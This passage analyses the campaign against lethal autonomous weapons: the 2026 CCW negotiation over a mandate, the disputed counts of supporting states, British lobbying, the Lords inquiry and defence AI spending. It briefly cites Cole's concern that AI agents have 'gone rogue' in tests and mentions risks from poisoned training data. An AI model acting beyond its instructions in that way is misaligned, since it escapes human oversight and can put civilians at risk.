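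By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol". States were also arguing about what the new agreement would do. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". This fitted the position Russia and the United States had taken in 2019, though Løvold does not say who proposed each phrase.

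On Friday afternoon, a new draft appeared on screen in a closed meeting. It proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", which would mostly specify and codify existing law. Delegates were unsure what the term meant, because the CCW is already a framework convention. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions through the night, hoping to bring in Russia and the United States. The "framework protocol" became a "protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". The next version dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a binding instrument, but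 Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument's legal status is open, so any state can later block its adoption as a protocol. The original proposal set a 2028 deadline, but Løvold does not say whether the final decision kept it.

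The other deletions probably matter more than the change of verb, which attracted the most attention. In UN usage, "elaborate" can mean writing a treaty. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. That committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW's new mandate calls for an unspecified instrument and does not require it to prohibit anything.

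Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but his details support the charge against Russia better, because the specific objections he reports from the last hours all came from Russia. He describes a general pattern of the United States weakening the text, in September and again in November. He clearly favours a treaty, and part of his account relies on what delegates told one another in the corridors.

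Van Rooijen, responding for Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already using the technology and that delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the result "an empty agreement" and blamed the consensus principle.

### How many states want a treaty?

Campaigners and reporters have quoted very different numbers of supporting states. These figures can't be treated as a single series, because each counts states that took a different action.

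| States | Date | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | October 2019 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| At least 120 | June 2025 | Negotiating new international law, with no forum specified |
| 42 | September 2025 | A joint statement that the GGE's draft was ready for negotiations |
| 164 | December 2025 | A General Assembly resolution |
| 76, including 70 CCW parties | September 2026 | Moving to negotiations |
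| 98 | November 2026 | A legally binding instrument |

The campaign's 2019 list named 30 states that had called for an outright ban at an international meeting since 2013. China was among them, but it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development or production. The list also included Ghana, which was not a party to the CCW. Many states that now want a treaty prefer a mixture of bans and rules, so they might not have qualified for the 2019 list.

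Wareham said in 2025 that at least 120 states favoured negotiating a new law. The 42 had put their names only to a statement about one draft in one forum. A government could easily favour a new law without joining that statement, because it disliked the draft, wanted talks elsewhere or was not a party to the convention. The difference between the two figures therefore does not mean that support collapsed in the three months between them.

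The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records 164 votes in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions. This is the largest count of supporting states, but the vote required the least commitment from governments, because a state can vote for such a resolution without agreeing to be bound by a treaty.

The most useful figure for the CCW is the 70 parties that supported moving to negotiations in September 2026, about 55 per cent of its 128 members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the highest figure from the Review Conference itself, at its mid-point. That figure shows how isolated the objectors were on whether there should be binding law at all. But under the consensus rule, 98 supporters have no more power to open negotiations than 42.

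### Whether to leave the CCW

Løvold concluded from the outcome that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue legal rules elsewhere. They could use the General Assembly, which includes every UN member and can open negotiations by majority vote, or hold their own conference, as the supporters of the landmine ban did. They could start from the rolling text, restore what the GGE had removed, including the duty to make weapons explainable, and reopen the question of a ban on weapons that target people.

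Defenders of the consensus rule argue that a treaty needs the states that own the weapons, and the same argument supports staying in the CCW. In 2017, a conference convened by the General Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated without Russia or the United States could likewise fail to attract the states that own them. Some of the states that support negotiations in Geneva might also hesitate to join talks elsewhere without their main military ally. France and Germany have said they are ready to negotiate within the CCW, which does not commit them to doing so anywhere else.

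This argument was stronger before November 2026. Russia and the United States had already opposed a binding instrument in 2019, and seven more years of talks did not produce even a mandate to negotiate one. States can keep attending the CCW while they negotiate elsewhere, so they need not lose contact with the objectors. The main drawback is that the treaty would bind fewer military powers, at least at first. Whether it is worth having depends on how much it would influence states outside it, and Minor expects that it would influence them.

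Drone Wars UK does not appear to have taken a side on whether a treaty should be negotiated inside or outside the CCW. In *Lucky Dip*, it called for Britain to be "fully involved" in international discussions and listed treaties among the possible controls, but did not name a forum. The choice of forum matters to its work because Britain prefers the CCW and boycotted the nuclear ban negotiations. If other states write a treaty outside the convention, campaigners will have to persuade the British government to join a process it has given no sign of wanting.

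## Campaigning for a change in British policy

A CCW protocol cannot be adopted if Britain objects, so campaigners have to persuade the British government, among others. Drone Wars UK does most of its work on autonomous weapons in Britain, alongside the other members of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

### Who does what

The United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK) hosts the campaign's coordinator. Article 36 supplies much of the legal policy, including the definition that Burt adopted, and handled the early correspondence with ministers. Drone Wars UK investigates what the Ministry of Defence is developing and buying. Amnesty International UK and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom also provide speakers, and both gave evidence to an all-party parliamentary group on AI in September 2022.

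Legal argument has little effect on a government that says it has no autonomous weapons and never will, so campaigners also have to find out what it is building.

### Letters to ministers

In April 2016 five organisations wrote to the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, and Cole signed for Drone Wars UK. The signatories asked Britain to endorse meaningful human control over individual attacks, explain how a weapon would stay under control after its release, and support a treaty. Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016) reproduces the letter and the reply.

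Tobias Ellwood, a Foreign Office minister, opposed the proposed treaty, arguing that existing law was sufficient, that more autonomous technology might reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more precise, and that it was too soon to ban something nobody could define. He also rejected the phrase "meaningful human control", saying that what counted as meaningful was "an almost entirely subjective judgment".

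British members of the campaign wrote again in December 2016. It is unclear whether Drone Wars UK signed this letter, though it signed the campaign's letter of December 2021. An official replied in January 2017 that the new GGE should first agree working definitions of autonomous weapons and of human control. Article 36 welcomed this in its paper *UK government*, because Britain had not previously accepted that states needed to discuss what human control meant.

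The official also wrote that Britain defined an autonomous weapon as one that understands "higher level intent and direction" and can choose its own course of action. He said that no such weapon existed or was likely to for many years. This definition would exclude an aircraft that circles above a road and dives at anything shaped like a tank, because the aircraft doesn't understand its commander's intent.

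By February 2024 campaigners had got their phrase into British policy. The Ministry of Defence now wrote that it maintained "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", though the qualification "context-appropriate" leaves the ministry to decide what involvement is appropriate. The government also refused in 2024 to define autonomous weapons because a definition might lead to a treaty, although it had objected to a treaty in 2016 on the grounds that nobody had defined them.

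### Work in Parliament

In the summer of 2021 the UK campaign set up an informal cross-party group of parliamentarians. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons* names five MPs and five members of the House of Lords, only one of them from the Conservative Party, which was then in government. Members receive briefings and invitations but do not have to support any particular policy, so the group's size is a poor measure of support for a treaty.

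UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons* counts more than twenty parliamentary questions and ten spoken interventions, mostly in 2021 and 2022. In November 2021 Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have required the government to review the use of AI in weapons and Britain's part in regulating them. He withdrew it, but the minister promised to keep talking to parliamentarians and campaigners.

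The government gave more detail in its answers to nine written questions in August and September 2022. The Bishop of Oxford asked for an assurance that a person would supervise a weapon at the moment of any decision to kill. The government did not give one, and answered that people could also exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance. The campaign accepts that in principle, since it too wants limits on where, when and against what a weapon operates, but it disagrees with the government about how tight they should be.

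Ministers also argued that a treaty would hamper legitimate research. UNA-UK pointed out that the same government wanted new legislation for autonomous ships, arguing that clear rules would help innovation. This fairly answers the claim that regulation always holds technology back, although the shipping law would make a technology easier to use and the treaty would ban some uses.

Drone Wars UK contributes to this work by mobilising its supporters. Its page *Urge your MP to oppose Killer Robots* provides a draft letter that argues for new international law but asks the MP only to join the cross-party group, so an MP could agree without pledging to support a treaty. The page advises supporters that a handwritten letter will have more impact than an email. Markus Campbell-Savours, a Labour MP, gave campaigners similar advice in 2025, recommending handwritten letters or original emails from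 constituents.

He was chairing the second of two roundtables held at Westminster that year. The speakers at the first, on 4 February, were Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt and Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Drew argued that the law itself had no gap, and that the gap in how states interpreted it had led to permissive uses of autonomous weapons. A government that thinks existing law is sufficient could accept this more easily than Burt's claim that the law does not cover the new situations. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2025) concluded that Britain's position was already "very close" to the panel's. That was optimistic, because Britain and the panel still disagreed about whether to have a treaty.

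The second roundtable followed the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, warned that a decision may be split between software on a weapon and software in a distant data centre, which makes it hard to say where autonomy begins. According to UNA-UK, all the panellists agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target lacks meaningful control. Neither published account names a speaker from Drone Wars UK, although its research on the army's ASGARD targeting network was directly relevant to that point.

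### Three reports on military AI

Drone Wars UK's *Off the Leash* (2018) traced how the ministry's research laboratory, a public research council, universities and arms companies were developing technology that an autonomous armed drone would need. One example was Taranis, an experimental stealth drone built by BAE Systems. Burt expected drones to become the first truly autonomous weapons. Burt spent a year on the report, using government data, Freedom of Information requests and open sources, according to The Guardian's *Britain funds research into drones that decide who they kill, says report*. The Open Society Foundations, a large American funder, paid for part of the work.

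This was evidence of research, not of a programme to build an autonomous weapon, and Burt described it as work on "the underpinning technology". The Register's *Yikes. UK military looking into building 'fully autonomous' killer drone tech* (2018) reported the ministry's response that a human would always be in control. The ministry could fund the research and still keep to that. Drone Wars UK's stronger criticism was that the ministry's definition was so futuristic that it ruled out nothing the armed forces might want in the short or medium term. The group's report recommended a binding promise never to use fully autonomous weapons and an annual list of the military AI research that the government funds.

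Drone Wars UK's *None too clever?* (2021) is a survey, not an investigation. It describes six military uses of AI, from intelligence work to autonomous weapons, and sorts the risks into three groups:

- **Legal and ethical.** It may be unclear who is responsible for a war crime, and troops under pressure may bypass safety features.
- **Operational.** A small amount of corrupted training data can badly distort a system's output, and enemies can hack or deceive it.
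- **Strategic.** Leaders may resort to force more readily, and fast-moving systems leave less time to stop a crisis from escalating.

Drone Wars UK complained in a briefing that the ministry had already taken significant decisions about military AI without publishing any ethical framework. The ministry published one six months later, in June 2022, but it had been promising one for some time, so the briefing probably had little influence.

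Drone Wars UK's *Fine words, Few assurances* (2022) criticises that framework and the AI strategy published with it. It called the ministry's approach "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment" and raised the suspicion that the ministry wanted an ethics policy mainly to show to critics. It also argued that governments already control encryption and nuclear, biological and chemical technology without stifling research. The first reaction from British campaign members, Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, had been more favourable, describing the government's recognition of a line machines should not cross as significant. The ministry does not appear to have replied publicly to either of Drone Wars UK's papers.

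A smaller Drone Wars UK project in 2023 gave campaigners firmer evidence. The group used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the minutes of the ministry's AI ethics panel. Its *Military AI* (2023) reported that guidance for staff was still in draft more than a year after the ministry had announced its principles. Such disclosures are becoming harder to get. The ministry had answered requests about its Reaper drones for a decade, but began refusing them at the start of 2023, citing the international situation.

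### The Lords inquiry of 2023

The House of Lords set up its Committee on AI in Weapon Systems in January 2023. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the cross-party group, had suggested it, and UNA-UK had been hoping for such an inquiry. The committee is probably the most substantial result of the campaign's work in Parliament. But Clement-Jones had chaired an earlier Lords committee on AI, which raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2018, so he might have proposed the new one without the campaign.

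The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, including Burt's. On 1 December 2023 it published *Proceed with Caution*, which contained 36 conclusions and recommendations. The government replied in February 2024. The table compares the committee's main recommendations with what Drone Wars UK had asked for, in Burt's evidence or earlier.

| Drone Wars UK's request | Lords committee | Government |
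|---|---|---|
| A broad definition of autonomous weapons | Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| A binding treaty | Swift agreement on an "effective international instrument" | Existing law is sufficient; continue talks in the GGE |
| A ban on weapons that target people | No recommendation | – |
| Meaningful human control of all weapons | Human control at every stage, from design to use | Already policy |
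| An independent regulator covering the armed forces | Independent auditing of AI systems and a committee to overhaul how the ministry buys them | Would consider outside expertise, possibly an independent body |
| An annual list of the AI research it funds | Annual figures for defence spending on AI | Too difficult for now; exploring options |
| Openness about the ethics panel | Publish its minutes, membership and terms of reference | Accepted |

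The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee did not go as far as Drone Wars UK on most points. It thought AI could make weapons more accurate and reduce casualties, and it wanted the ministry to proceed carefully rather than stop. Drone Wars UK nevertheless credited it with "an unequivocal position in support of an international treaty". This overstates the recommendation, because the committee's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) explained that an instrument could be a binding treaty or a set of non-binding measures, and did not choose between them.

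The government conceded most on procedure. It agreed to publish the minutes of the ethics panel's first six meetings, some of which Drone Wars UK had already obtained. It agreed that anyone who operates an autonomous weapon needs proper training, though it added that they need not know as much as a software engineer. It also promised detailed guidance on putting its ethical principles into practice, which Drone Wars UK had long wanted. It did not change its position on the two recommendations most likely to lead to new law, which concerned the definition and the international instrument.

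Drone Wars UK had expected the committee's recommendations to be hard to "side-step" because of its members' standing in British politics and defence. After the government replied, Drone Wars UK complained that the government was merely following the course it had already planned. The Lords debated the report in April 2024 (Hansard, 2024), but on a motion to "take note" of it, which does not bind ministers.

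Drone Wars UK also suggested that pressure from the committee might have helped persuade Britain to support a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. The committee had not yet published its report, so any influence must have come from the inquiry. The government has published nothing that confirms the suggestion.

### The spending plans of 2026

The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, allocates £298 billion to defence over four years. That includes over £5 billion for drones and other autonomous systems and £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, a network that will use AI to link sensors, commanders and weapons. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) lists a further figure of over £5 billion for military AI.

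These sums overlap, so they should not be added together. The ministry includes ASGARD in its £5 billion for uncrewed systems, but ASGARD is also the army's part of the Digital Targeting Web. Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan* gives a larger figure of £7.5 billion, which covers both the targeting web and the "Digital Backbone", the ministry's wider data and communications network. In 2024 the ministry told the Lords that it could not easily separate spending on AI from the programmes that use it. The overlaps suggest the difficulty was real, but they also make it harder for Parliament to check the spending.

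In his Drone Wars UK post, Cole objects first to the cost. The government had already cut £6 billion from overseas aid to pay for military technology, and it cut energy and transport budgets when it published the plan. He also finds it "extremely worrying" that the ministry intends to use AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves, even though such agents have "gone rogue" in tests.

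Drone Wars UK objects mainly to the speed of the targeting web. It argues that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will "inevitably" kill more civilians. The air defence failures that Bode and Watts studied lend some support to the claim about oversight, but the claim about civilian deaths is less certain. Software could also help staff to spot civilians, if commanders used the time it saved for checking instead of for more strikes. The army's stated aim of becoming ten times more lethal suggests that they would choose more strikes. Drone Wars UK also cites a press report that ASGARD could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if legal and ethical views changed.

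The government's case rests on the threat from Russia. The ministry says NATO is warning that Russia could be ready to use force against the alliance by the end of the decade. It also says that the war with Iran has shown the need for better air and missile defences, and that the United States expects Europe to do more for its own security. In *Defence Investment Plan*, his statement to Parliament as defence secretary, Jarvis said it would be "reckless to ignore the lessons from Ukraine", where military technology had advanced faster than ever. He presented the shorter time from decision to strike as a benefit. If an army takes hours to attack a missile launcher, the launcher will often have moved.

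Drone Wars UK replies that more drones and autonomous weapons will make Britain and everyone else less safe, and that the money should go to diplomacy and preventing conflict. It does not explain how that would deter a Russian attack in the next few years. But the treaty is about how much control people should have over each strike, and the Russian threat does not settle that question. Burt's treaty would leave much of the plan intact, but it could affect the planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft if they were to select and attack targets themselves. The ministry calls these aircraft "autonomous fighter jets" and has given them £300 million.
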